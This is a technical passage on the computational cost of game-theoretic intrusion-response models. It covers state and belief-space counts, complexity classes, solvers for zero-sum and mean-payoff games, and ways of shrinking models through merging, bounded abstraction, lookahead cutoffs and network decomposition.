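In a three-level model, the defender's options multiply with the attacker's. In Brown and colleagues' 69-line test grid, the defender can protect eight lines in about 8.4 billion ways. For each of these, the attacker can cut four of the other 61 lines in 521,855 ways. The model has to calculate how the operator would reroute the power in each case. At a millisecond per case, checking every combination would take about 138,000 years. A count this large rules out checking every case, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hopeless, since Brown and colleagues did find the best defence.

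### Counting states

If each component is either compromised or clean, n components give 2ⁿ states. The 12 leaves in Zonouz's power-grid example give 4,096 states, and 40 leaves would give about 1.1 × 10¹². If each of the 12 components could also be under repair, there would be 3¹² = 531,441 states. In general, the number of states is the product of the number of conditions each component can be in. Lye and Wing reached about 4 billion states this way with only three machines and a measure of traffic.

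This count is an upper limit, because the game may never reach some of the states. Suppose an intruder has to take over 12 machines in a fixed order, and the defender can only clean all of them at once. Then only 13 of the 4,096 states can occur. Such restrictions are worth checking for before giving up on a model.

### Counting sequences of moves

A solver can also look ahead from the current state without listing the others. It builds a *game tree*, which branches at every move, and works back from the ends of the branches, called leaves. (These are not the leaves of an attack-response tree.) With 10 options per move and a lookahead of six moves, three by each side, the tree has 10^6, or a million, leaves. If every move can also succeed or fail, each option splits in two and the tree has 20^6, or 64 million, leaves.

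*Alpha-beta pruning* skips branches that can't affect the answer. In the file-server table, suppose the intruder sees each response before he acts. The administrator first reads the whole row for isolating the server and finds a worst case of 80. The first entry he reads for resetting the credentials is encryption, which causes 90. Resetting therefore has a worse worst case than isolating, so he can skip the other two entries in that row. The first entry for watching is 100, so he can skip the rest of that row too. He has found the min-max response after reading five of the nine entries.

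For a tree with b options per move and d moves, the smallest number of leaves the solver has to examine is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. This gives five for the file-server table and 1,999 for the tree with a million leaves. But the solver achieves this only if it examines the best options first. If the administrator starts with watching and leaves the worst attack in each row until last, he may have to read all nine entries. Pruning also relies on the players taking turns. When they move simultaneously, a response with a bad worst case may still belong in the best mixed strategy, so the solver can't discard it in this way.

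Even ideal pruning only about doubles how far ahead a search can look. With 10 options at each of twelve moves, the search must still evaluate about two million leaves. Listing states is better when many sequences of moves lead to the same state. For example, an intruder can compromise three machines in six orders, which are six branches of the tree but only one final state.

### Why belief states are worse

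A defender who doesn't know the state has to plan for every belief he might hold about it, and there are infinitely many. Rounding the probabilities makes the number finite, but it grows quickly with the number of states. If probabilities are rounded to steps of 0.1, four states give 286 belief states, and 4,096 states give about 3.7 × 10^29.

Assuming that the components are independent reduces the number of belief states, because the defender then needs only one probability for each component. With 12 components and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11^12, or about 3.1 × 10^12, belief states. That is still far more than the 4,096 underlying states. The assumption is also doubtful when an intruder uses one machine to reach the next.

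The defender could instead consider only the beliefs he might reach from his present one. If he has three responses and can then see any of four patterns of alerts, each round multiplies the number of possible histories by 12, giving about three million after six rounds. Some histories may lead to the same belief, but small differences in the probabilities usually make the beliefs different. The beliefs also depend on the attacker's strategy, so the solver may have to recalculate them whenever it changes its estimate of that strategy.

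### What counts as an efficient method

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. The class of yes-or-no questions that such methods can answer is called *P*. For an input of size n, a method that takes n³ steps needs eight times as many when the input doubles, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs twice as many when the input grows by a single item.

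*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Can an attacker with three strikes black out at least 50 towns?" is in NP if one attack can be simulated quickly, because the attack itself is the proof. Finding the attack may be much harder than checking it. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP.

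Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, which makes P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

NP-hardness no longer suggests that the time must grow exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that it must for satisfiability, the problem of setting each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. The practical effect may be small. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven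 clause learning, the standard technique in practical solvers.

P and NP-hardness describe how the work of solving a problem grows in the worst case, so they don't determine whether a particular game can be solved in practice. An NP-hard problem with 20 sites may take a second to solve, while a polynomial method may be impractical on a table with 10^13 rows.

### Solving a single table

To find the best mixed strategy for a zero-sum table, the defender chooses probabilities x(r) and a number v that solve a linear program:

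minimise v, subject to: the sum over r of x(r)D(r, a) ≤ v for every attack a,

where the probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. For the file-server game, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ for isolating, resetting and watching, the constraints for the three attacks are

20x₁ + 90x₂ + 100x₃ ≤ v
80x₁ + 30x₂ + 100x₃ ≤ v
50x₁ + 50x₂ + 60x₃ ≤ v.

The solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1/2, x₃ = 0 and v = 55, as before. The program has one unknown for each response, plus v, and one main constraint for each attack.

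Linear programs have had polynomial-time methods since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in the 1970s. But as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the guarantee was only *weakly polynomial*, meaning that the bound on the number of arithmetic operations depended on the number of digits in the data as well as the number of unknowns and constraints. Changing a damage figure from 20 to 20.137 could therefore raise the bound even though the table stayed the same size.

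In November 2026, OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, which removes this dependence. The number of arithmetic operations needed to solve a zero-sum table now has a polynomial bound that depends only on the numbers of rows and columns. This settles one of the main open questions in optimisation, but it makes little difference to someone with a table to solve, because the usual tool, George Dantzig's simplex method from the 1940s, was already fast enough. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," Huiberts told Quanta Magazine in *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

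Huiberts thinks OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released at the same time, has limited practical relevance. In textbook form, the simplex method moves along the edges of a many-sided shape from one corner to the next. The disproof shows that some shapes have corners so far apart that no method of this kind can always finish in polynomial time. But the smallest shape that the proof constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real software doesn't follow the textbook method. Software often shifts the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues have proved that versions of the simplex method that do this run in polynomial time.

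Neither result reduces the size of the table. With ten teams on 100 sites, the linear program still has 1.7 × 10^13 unknowns, so even a method whose work was proportional to that number would be too slow for most users.

### Solving turn-based games over states

In a turn-based game with discounting and no fixed end, each player needs only one choice for each state. Three responses in each of 4,096 states still give about 10^1954 strategies, too many to try. *Strategy iteration* tries only a few. It starts with any strategy for the defender and calculates the damage from each state when the attacker plays a best response. In every state where another response would lower the total damage, assuming those figures apply afterwards, it switches to that response. It repeats both steps until no switch lowers the damage.

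The game with two components, A and B, illustrates the method. Restarting either component costs 3, a full shutdown costs 16 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the defender starts by always waiting.

| Defender's strategy | Neither compromised | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always wait** | 186 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Restart if one is compromised, otherwise wait** | 87 | 90 | 90 | 200 |
| **Restart if one is compromised, shut down if both are** | 87 | 90 | 90 | 103 |

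Under the initial strategy, restarting A when only A is compromised would cost 3 + 186 = 189, which is less than 200, so the defender switches to restarting it. The same applies to B. A shutdown would cost 16 + 186 = 202, so he keeps waiting when both are compromised. Once restarts have lowered the damage from the clean state to 87, a shutdown costs 103, and he switches to shutting down in that case. No further switch helps, so the method ends after examining three of the 256 possible strategies.

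Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for any fixed discount factor γ. Their bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so it is weakest for a defender who cares about the distant future.

A defender who cares only about the long-run average damage has no discount factor. If nothing happens by chance, this is a *mean-payoff game*. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, explain why such games have long puzzled computer scientists. The question "can the defender keep the average at or below 5?" is in NP, because a good strategy for the defender proves a "yes", and we can check that strategy quickly by computing the attacker's best response. A good strategy for the attacker proves a "no" in the same way, so the question is also in *co-NP*. Problems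 in both classes often turn out to be easy, but in October 2026 Dorfman and Zwick still described mean-payoff games as not known to be in P.

Several results from the autumn of 2026 have made that statement out of date. On October 5, OpenAI released an algorithm for turn-based mean-payoff games that may include chance. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it with related algorithms for other games on graphs. The algorithm takes at most 2^O((log L)²) steps, where L is the length of the input. This bound is *quasi-polynomial*, between polynomial and exponential. If the hidden constant were 1, an input of 1,000 bits would give a bound of about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for 2^L. This is a major theoretical improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a usable run time.

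*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of random positions is fixed. A *random position* is one where chance, rather than a player, selects the next move. A game with no random positions is an ordinary mean-payoff game, so mean-payoff games are in P.

Lu and colleagues' method first solves games with discounting but no chance. It keeps a strategy for the defender that guarantees the damage is at most U, and one for the attacker that guarantees it is at least L, so the value of the game is between L and U. Each round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest gap between U and L. Halving alone would never bring the gap to zero, but the possible gaps fall into a limited number of ranges, which gives a polynomial bound on the number of rounds. The bound doesn't depend on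 the discount factor, so the method can use a factor close enough to 1 that the strategies it finds are also optimal for the long-run average. One of its steps adapts a construction from OpenAI's linear-programming algorithm.

The method handles chance by replacing a random position with a fixed payoff x and solving the simpler game. The correct x equals the average payoff the random position would then have produced. The method takes N^O(2^k) operations in total, where N measures the size of the game and k is the number of random positions, so each additional random position at least doubles the exponent in the bound.

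This restriction is serious for intrusion response. Suppose the attacker can try to compromise any clean component in a 12-component system, and each attempt can fail. There are then 24,576 combinations of a state and an attack, each leading to its own random position. The guarantee is useful for games with two or three chance events, but not for games where every action can fail.

Another of the November results removes the limit. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for the optimal strategy in a stochastic zero-sum game with perfect information, a turn-based game in which both sides see the state. Andersson and Miltersen showed in 2009 that the discounted and long-run average versions of such games are equivalent up to polynomial factors, so an efficient algorithm for either version gives one for the other.

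As with linear programming, these results matter less to practitioners than to theorists, because strategy iteration was already fast on real games. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps explain this speed. It proves that, for games without chance, a variant of strategy iteration runs in polynomial expected time after small random changes to the game's numbers. Any slow cases depend on a precise arrangement of payoffs that estimated damage figures are unlikely to reproduce.

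Dorfman and Zwick's main result is still a good reason to save the defender's strategy along with the values of the states. In a discounted game, a defender who knows the value of every state can find the best response by looking one move ahead. This can fail when losses are averaged over the long run. Suppose the defender loses 10 per round until they repair a compromised server, and 1 per round afterwards. The lowest long-run average loss is 1 from either state, because a few rounds of higher losses at the start don't affect it. Based on the values alone, waiting one more round is as good as repairing now, but a defender who always waits loses 10 every round. Dorfman and Zwick show that recovering good strategies from the values is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game from scratch.

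When the players move simultaneously, each state has its own table, and the solver solves a linear program for every state on each pass. The exact value of the game may be irrational, as in the following game with one state and two options for each side. The damage is 1 if both choose their first option or both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. If both choose their first option, there is also a 50% chance that the game repeats. The value satisfies V = (1 + V/2)/(2 + V/2), so V = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56. A solver that works with fractions can only approximate this value, but an approximation is good enough for damage estimates.

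### When the two sides want different things

Even a single table can be hard to solve if the game is not zero-sum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player table is *PPAD-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution that can be found by following a path through a network, but the path may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of these problems. Lye and Wing's intrusion game was general-sum, which is one reason its 18 states took so long to solve.

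Stackelberg strategies are easier to compute if the modeller can write out the payoff table. For each attack, a linear program finds the defender's best probabilities among those that make this attack the attacker's best response. The defender then chooses the best of these results. For the file-server intruder who only wants money, the lowest expected damage is 43.3 if his best response is to encrypt and 63.3 if it is to copy, so the administrator should steer him towards encryption.

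The game becomes much harder to solve when the defender doesn't know which type of attacker he faces. One type may want money and another publicity, so each has its own best response, and the simple method needs a linear program for every combination of responses. With 100 targets and five types, that means 100^5, or 10 billion, linear programs.

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, considers games of this sort in which the defender assigns r teams to a set of targets, and the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a team is there. With 100 targets and five types, a complete description of the game needs only 1,200 payoffs, five probabilities and the number of teams. With ten teams, the written-out table has 1.7 × 10^13 rows. Conitzer and his colleagues have proved that finding the best Stackelberg strategy from the short description is NP-hard.

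Since 2015, Conitzer has asked whether a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* of such a game can be found in polynomial time. In this equilibrium, each type of attacker chooses a best response to the defender's probabilities, and the defender chooses a best response to the average behaviour of all the types. He and his colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they can't prove that it always runs in polynomial time. If it does, that would reverse the usual order, since finding a Nash equilibrium is the harder problem for games whose tables can be written out. A similar algorithm provably runs in polynomial time when there is only one attacker type, which makes several attacks at once.

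A defender who only wants to cap his own expected damage avoids both problems. The cap has to hold at every target no matter who attacks, so he can leave the attacker types and their payoffs out of the model. He then solves a small linear program whose unknowns are the cap and, for each target, the probability that a team covers it.

### Interdiction and other games with short descriptions

A zero-sum game can still be hard to solve, because finding even one best response can be hard. Shakarian and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best response in their power-grid game is NP-complete. Their proof uses a grid in which every node both produces and consumes power, and the lines have enough capacity that none overload. A node loses power if the attacker destroys it or cuts it off from every other node. To black out the whole grid, the attacker therefore has to destroy a set of nodes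 that touches every line. Finding a small set that does this is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-complete. In a chain of five nodes, the second and fourth touch every line, but no known method is fast on every large network.

The defender's best response is easy to compute in two cases. If he knows which nodes the attacker will hit and can harden that many, he hardens all of them. If the attacker can hit only one node, the defender ranks the nodes by the probability of an attack times the damage, and hardens as many as he can from the top. Computing the best response is NP-complete if the attacker can hit more nodes than the defender can harden, or if the attacker randomises among attacks on several nodes.

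Adding one node at a time to the attack plan doesn't reliably work either. If a town has two power stations and either can supply it, destroying one achieves nothing. A method that looks for the best single addition would therefore give each station a value of zero, although destroying both blacks out the town. Shakarian and colleagues use a three-node network like this one to show that the gain from a further strike can rise as well as fall. The standard guarantee for such step-by-step methods requires diminishing returns, so it doesn't apply here.

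Their attacker's problem is similar to a two-level interdiction model, except that the grid responds according to physical rules rather than an operator's choices. A three-level model adds the defender's decision. Checking a claim that some defence keeps the damage below $500,000 requires showing that no attack within the budget does that much damage, which may itself be an NP-hard task. Questions of the form "is there a defence such that no attack does more than this?" belong to a class one level above NP, and the hardest of them probably have no short proofs.

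Games over states have a similar problem when a tree or a set of rules generates the states. The description of Zonouz's tree has one line for each leaf, but n leaves produce 2ⁿ states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the length of the description. A cleverer algorithm might avoid exponential time for a particular kind of tree by not listing the states, but no algorithm can avoid it for every game with a short description. Chess on an n × n board has a short description, and solving it provably takes exponential time, whether or not P equals NP.

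### Cost per state and number of states

The computation needed to solve a game over states is roughly the number of states, times the work per state in each pass, times the number of passes. If each pass multiplies the error by γ = 0.9, reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 passes. A computer that processes a million states per second would then need about 66 seconds for every million states in the game.

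| Components | States | One pass | 66 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | 4,096 | 0.004 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| **20** | about 1 million | 1 second | 69 seconds |
| **30** | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes | 20 hours |
| **40** | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days | 2.3 years |

Better algorithms and faster computers reduce the time per state or the number of passes, but adding components raises the number of states, which soon outweighs these savings. If each component doubles the number of states and the work is proportional to that number, doubling the computer's speed allows one more component in the same time, and a computer a thousand times faster allows about ten. If the work grows with the square of the number of states, the faster computer allows only about five.

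Other choices in the model also affect how many components it can include. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the number of passes from 66 to 688, which lengthens the computation about as much as adding three components. If simultaneous moves require a linear program in each state, and this takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, the effect is like adding another ten. In one hour of computing time, a modeller can solve the turn-based game with 25 components at γ = 0.9, but only 12 with both changes. Leaving 15 components out of a 40-component model, by contrast, divides the number of states by 32,768.

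## Reducing the number of states

The crudest way to shrink a model is to leave out components. Other methods keep the components but simplify how they interact, limit what the attacker can do, reduce the number of situations the defender distinguishes, or shorten how far ahead the defender looks.

All of these simplifications can introduce errors, and in a minimax model the direction of an error matters as much as its size. If a simplification overstates the damage, the defender still has a valid upper limit on it, though perhaps a loose one. If it understates the damage, the defender loses the guarantee that made a minimax model attractive.

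### Treating components as independent

If the components don't affect each other, the modeller can split one game of 2ⁿ states into n games of two states each. For 40 components, that means 80 states instead of 1.1 × 10¹². The split is exact if the success of an attack on one component doesn't depend on the others, the total damage is the sum of the separate damages, and neither player has a limit that applies across components, such as one move per round.

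The game with components A and B breaks the second and third conditions. The damage is 4 if the attacker holds only A, 6 if he holds only B, and 20 if he holds both. Suppose he holds A, restarting it adds 3 to the defender's loss, and he has one move after the response. If the modeller splits the game in two, the attacker gets a move in each half. In A's half, he retakes A after a restart, so the loss is 7 if the defender restarts and 4 if the defender waits. In B's half, he takes B, which adds 6 either way. The defender therefore waits and expects a total loss of 10. In the real game, the attacker uses his single move to take B, so the loss is 20 if the defender waits and 9 if the defender restarts A.

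A modeller can look for such links by comparing the damage from losing each pair of components with the sum of their separate damages. Forty components have only 780 pairs. The modeller can then keep linked components together in one game, where even a group of ten has only 1,024 states. Checking pairs doesn't find every link. In Zonouz's power grid, any one of three generators can supply all the customers, so losing two does no damage and the check misses the link among the three.

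### Assuming the attacker never loses ground

In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed simplifying attack graphs with the *monotonicity assumption*, which states that no step makes the attacker lose anything he has already gained. The order of his steps then doesn't matter. The modeller marks everything the attacker holds at the start, adds whatever he can reach from there in one step, and repeats until nothing new appears. With 40 components, this takes at most 40 passes of 40 checks each, or 1,600 checks.

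The assumption can overstate what the attacker achieves. Suppose one attack gives him control of a mail server but crashes a directory service that he needs for another attack. He can't carry out both, but the method marks both as possible. It still gives a valid upper limit on the damage, but it shows only what he could reach with unlimited moves. If he has time to take just three machines, finding the most damaging three may still be hard.

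A bigger problem is that most responses are meant to undo the attacker's gains. In Zonouz's Response and Recovery Engine, attacks only add compromised parts and responses remove them, so the assumption that the attacker never loses ground holds between two responses but not over a whole incident. A model that applied it to the whole incident would show no benefit from restarting a compromised machine. The assumption is better suited to decisions made before an attack, such as where to install firewalls, because these remove steps from the graph before the attacker starts.

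### Merging similar states

Some states can be merged without making the model less accurate. If a network has 12 identical workstations, the state only needs to record how many of them the attacker holds, which gives 13 states instead of 4,096. This is exact as long as the machines are interchangeable for both players.

Most states are similar but not equivalent, and merging them can hide the worst attack. Suppose an intruder controls either a print server or a backup server, and the damage so far is 5 in both cases, so the modeller merges the two states. The intruder can next spread to a workstation or delete the backups. The defender can prevent both by cleaning the server first, at a cost of 20. In past incidents, 95% of intruders at this stage held the print server, so the modeller averages the damage figures with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The table shows the further damage if the defender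 waits.

| | Spread to a workstation | Delete the backups | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intruder holds the print server** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Intruder holds the backup server** | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| **Merged state** | 10 | 5 | 10 |

In the merged state, deleting the backups looks like the milder attack. The defender waits, because a worst case of 10 is better than losing 20, and an intruder on the backup server can then cause damage of 100. The weight of 0.05 is little reassurance, because intruders will choose the backup server once they learn that the defender treats the two servers alike.

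A safer merger uses the larger figure in each column, which is 10 for spreading and 100 for deleting. The defender then always cleans the server, at a cost of 20. This is 10 more than necessary if the intruder holds the print server, but it is a valid upper limit. Using the smaller figure in each column gives a lower limit of 10. The true cost in both original states is therefore between 10 and 20, and the modeller can decide whether a gap of 10 justifies separating the states again.

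*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes software that automates this process. Storm calculates probabilities in models that combine chance with free choices. It starts with a coarse grouping of the states and builds a smaller game that keeps the uncertainty added by the grouping separate from the choices in the original model. Solving this game gives lower and upper bounds on the probability the user wants. If the bounds are too far apart, Storm splits some of the groups and tries again. Combining the uncertainty from grouping with the model's own choices would be simpler, but the bounds would be very loose.

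Merging only states with similar transitions saves little memory when many states have similar values but different transitions. *Magnifying Lens Abstraction for Stochastic Games with Discounted and Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Roy, 2011) presents a method for this case that stores bounds for each group of states and examines the individual states of one group at a time. The method works for turn-based games with discounting, but for long-run averages it handles only games in which every state has the same value.

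### Putting a limit on the error

Sandholm and Singh (2012), in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*, show how to calculate a limit on the harm a merger can do. Their framework covers merged states and merged options, and uses two measurements:

- The *payoff error* ε_R is the largest difference between a payoff in the original game and the corresponding payoff in the smaller one. For the two servers it is 95, because the merged state gives deleting the backups a damage of 5 when the true figure can be 100.
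- The *transition error* ε_T measures how far the smaller game's probabilities are from the true ones. For each group of next states, one takes the largest error in the probability of moving into that group, and then adds up these errors over all the groups.

Suppose the game has k moves left and the largest total payoff in the smaller game is W. For any pair of strategies, the values in the two games then differ by at most

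f = kε_R + (k − 1)Wε_T.

Sandholm and Singh prove that if both players use an equilibrium of the smaller game to play the original one, neither can gain more than 2kf by switching to another strategy. In a zero-sum game, this limits how much extra damage an attacker can do by exploiting distinctions that the defender's model ignores. The equilibrium has to be optimal from every state, including states that the players don't expect to reach.

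The limit is often too loose to be useful. With five moves, a largest total of 100, a payoff error of 1 and a transition error of 0.02, f is 13 and the limit is 130, which is more than the largest total. Reducing the errors to 0.1 and 0.001 lowers the limit to 9. The limit is especially loose for long games. If damage builds up steadily, W grows in proportion to k, so f grows roughly with the square of k and the limit roughly with the cube of k.

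Without a limit of this kind, the modeller can't assume that a more detailed model produces a better strategy. In an example from Sandholm and Singh, an attacker hits location A or B, and a defender guards A, guards B or stands between them. The defender gets 2 for guarding the right location, 0 for guarding the wrong one and 1 for standing between. If the modeller leaves out the attack on B, the defender guards A, and a real attacker hits B. If the modeller also leaves out the option of guarding A, the defender stands between the locations, which is an optimal strategy in the full game. The more detailed of these two models produces the worse strategy because the real attacker isn't restricted to the options in the model.

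Finding a good merger can itself be difficult. Sandholm and Singh prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the game has two players and one move, and only options are merged. They offer two algorithms that work backwards from the end of the game, one that merges greedily and one that solves an integer program.

*Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) derives limits on the *duality gap* in zero-sum games over states. The duality gap is the most damage the attacker can do against the defender's strategy minus the least damage the defender can suffer against the attacker's strategy. It is zero when both strategies are optimal.

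Another approach is to measure the loss after solving the smaller game. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) compares the quality of the strategy found using the abstraction with a bound on the best possible result in the full game. The largest possible loss averaged between 0.5% and 1.0%, depending on the size of the game. This is much more encouraging than most proved limits, but the full-game bound is hard to get for the large games where abstraction is most useful.

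### Acting on the most likely state

Because there are far more belief states than actual states, Zonouz's engine finds the most likely state and responds as if it were the true one. If the components are independent, the engine treats each one as compromised when its probability of being compromised is above 50%.

Zonouz considers this reasonable because the most likely state is far more probable than any other. That can be true even when this state is almost certainly wrong. If the defender is 90% sure about each of 12 components, the most likely state has a probability of 28%. With 40 components the probability falls to 1.5%, although the state is still nine times as likely as the next most likely one.

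The shortcut also ignores how much damage the less likely states would cause. In the two-component game, the defender should restart A if the probability that the attacker holds it is above 21%. Using the most likely state raises this threshold to 50%. At a probability of 40%, he would therefore wait, with an expected total of 11.6, compared with 9 if he restarted A.

A better shortcut is to calculate the total for each response in every state and then average the totals, weighted by the belief state. In this example, the shortcut restores the 21% threshold. However, it still assumes that the defender will know the state after his next move, so it gives him no reason to run a scan that would reveal which machines the attacker holds. Acting on the most likely state has the same flaw.

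### Cutting off the lookahead

Even when the engine treats the current state as known, a tree with n leaves still has 2ⁿ states. The engine therefore uses *envelope* search, which examines only states near the current one:

1. Start with an envelope that contains only the current state.
2. Find the fringe, which consists of the states outside the envelope that the current strategy could reach in one step from inside it. Use a rough estimate for the value of each one.
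3. Add one fringe state to the envelope and calculate its value from the states that can follow it.
4. Recalculate the best responses within the envelope, and update the earlier states that lead to the new one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out or the envelope contains every state.

For example, suppose the attacker holds A and restarting A costs 5. If the rough estimate ignores the attacker's next move, waiting looks better, at a cost of 4. The search then examines what follows from waiting and finds that the attacker can take B, which raises the cost to 20, so the strategy switches to restarting. The search next examines what follows from restarting and finds a total cost of 11. This is still less than 20, so the strategy stays the same.

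The search can be interrupted at any time and still return a response, which is useful during an attack. It corrects estimates that make a response look too good, because the strategy chooses that response and the search examines what follows. But if an estimate makes a good response look bad, the error can persist, because the strategy avoids that response and the search may never examine the states that would correct the estimate.

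Zonouz timed the engine on one desktop computer with a 2.2 GHz processor and 2 GB of memory, and published the results in 2011. Every gate in the test trees had two inputs and was equally likely to be an AND or an OR gate.

| States built | Nodes in the tree | Time to choose a response |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | up to 45 | about 2 minutes |
| **Within 4 steps** | 120 | 30 seconds |
| **Within 2 steps** | over 900 | under 40 seconds |

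About half the nodes in such a tree are leaves. A tree with 45 nodes therefore has about 8 million states, while one with 900 nodes has about 10^135. The engine could handle the larger trees only by ignoring almost all of their states, and faster hardware would make little difference.

These timings measure how quickly the engine chooses a response, not how good the response is. Zonouz doesn't report comparing the responses from short lookahead with those from the full solution, though he could have done so on trees with up to 45 nodes. He does compare the engine's recovery costs with those of a fixed table of responses, on a tree with six leaves. The engine never did worse than the table when the players alternated, but it did worse from 5 of the 64 starting states when the attacker had two moves for each response. This comparison tests the assumption that the players alternate, not the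 short lookahead.

If the damage in any round is at most M, cutting off the lookahead after k rounds changes a state's value by at most γᵏM/(1 − γ), which is γᵏ times the largest possible total, M/(1 − γ). Zonouz sets γ to 0.99 in his timing tests. Even if each of the four steps were a full round, the limit on the error would be 96% of the largest total. Reducing that limit to 1% would take 459 rounds, or 44 if γ were 0.9.

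So a lookahead of two or four steps has no useful guarantee at this discount factor. It may still choose the right response, because the choice depends only on how the responses compare, and the next few moves may be enough to determine that. But a short lookahead can also choose the wrong one. When the attacker holds both A and B, a defender who looks one round ahead accepts the damage, while one who looks two rounds ahead shuts the system down.

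The practical advantage of a simplification with a proved limit is that the modeller can calculate the limit and find out whether it is too loose to use, which a short run time would not show.

### Adjusting the horizon to the attacker's progress

In *A fictitious play-based response strategy for multistage intrusion defense systems*, Luo, Szidarovszky and colleagues (2013) adjust the lookahead to how close the intruder is to his goal. A fixed lookahead would be the same whether he was making a first probe or about to steal the data. Their game is not zero-sum, because the attacker and the defender can value the same outcome differently.

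After detecting an attack, the defender searches, for each possible response, for the shortest sequence of moves by which the attacker could still reach a goal. The length of that sequence becomes the lookahead for that response. For example, if weak blocking leaves the attacker two moves from the chief executive's computer and strong blocking leaves him four, the defender looks two exchanges ahead after weak blocking and four after strong blocking.

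The totals for the two responses then cover different lengths of time, which would make the strong response look worse if the defender ignored later losses. Luo and colleagues therefore add an estimate of those losses. They divide each attack into phases and assume that the potential loss rises by the same amount with each phase. If a goal is worth 100 and the attack has four phases, an attack in its second phase adds 50. This is simple to calculate, but an attacker who is halfway through the phases doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success.

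The defender next predicts how likely each attack is, assuming that attackers more often choose the attacks that benefit them more. He then picks the response with the lowest sum of expected loss and a penalty for variance. The calculation averages over predicted attacks, although Luo and colleagues describe it as minimising the damage in the worst case. An attacker who doesn't behave as predicted can cause more damage than the defender expects, so the method gives no min-max guarantee.

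Luo and colleagues simulated 16 attacks on a small company network and compared their method with two simpler rules. Average losses were 36% higher than with their method when the rule was to block all traffic to the affected service, and 22% higher when it was to minimise the loss from the current attack alone. (They report the 36% and 22% as reductions, but their results give average reductions of about 26% and 17%.) The simulations suggest that looking ahead is worthwhile, but they don't show that an adjustable horizon is better than a fixed one, because neither simpler rule looks ahead.

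### Splitting the network into parts

Giving each component its own game can be exact, even for a large network, if the model satisfies certain conditions. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, set out such conditions for a zero-sum game in which both players have incomplete information. Their test network has 64 nodes, including servers, switches and gateways, and provides ten services, such as web pages and email. They call the group of nodes that provides each service a *workflow*.

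The state records which of six zones each node is in, whether the attacker has discovered it, and whether he has compromised it. Shutting a node down or sending its traffic to a decoy network counts as moving it to a special zone. Each node therefore has 24 possible states, and the whole network of 64 nodes has 24^64, or about 2 × 10^88. Treating each node as a separate game reduces the total to 64 × 24, or 1,536 states.

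The game splits into one subgame per workflow under these conditions:

- Each node, apart from the main gateway, belongs to only one workflow.
- The alerts from a node depend only on that node's state.
- A node's next state depends only on its present state and on what the players do to it.
- The total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the workflows.

Splitting a workflow into nodes takes another step, because the usefulness of a node depends on the nodes behind it. Hammar and Stadler assume that the nodes form a tree, and that each node's usefulness is proportional to the number of working nodes in its branch, including itself. Suppose a load balancer has one web server behind it. The load balancer's branch contains both nodes, and the web server's branch contains only itself. Adding up the two branches counts the load balancer once and the web server twice. The total is therefore a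 weighted sum with a separate term for each node, and the weights depend only on the shape of the tree. Hammar's thesis uses this rearrangement to give a simpler proof than the original paper's.

The rearrangement works only if each node's own state alone determines whether the node is working. If shutting down the load balancer also cut off the web server, the terms would no longer be separate.

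Each node's game then splits once more, into *which* response to use and *when* to use it. Every response in the model removes the attacker from the node completely and makes him rediscover it. The best choice of response therefore depends only on the node's zone, which the defender can see. The timing depends on his belief about whether the node is undiscovered, discovered or compromised. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best response to a given attacker strategy has a threshold form, provided that higher alert counts consistently point to a more advanced attack. They approximate it with the rule

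respond if P(discovered) + θ₁P(compromised) > θ₂.

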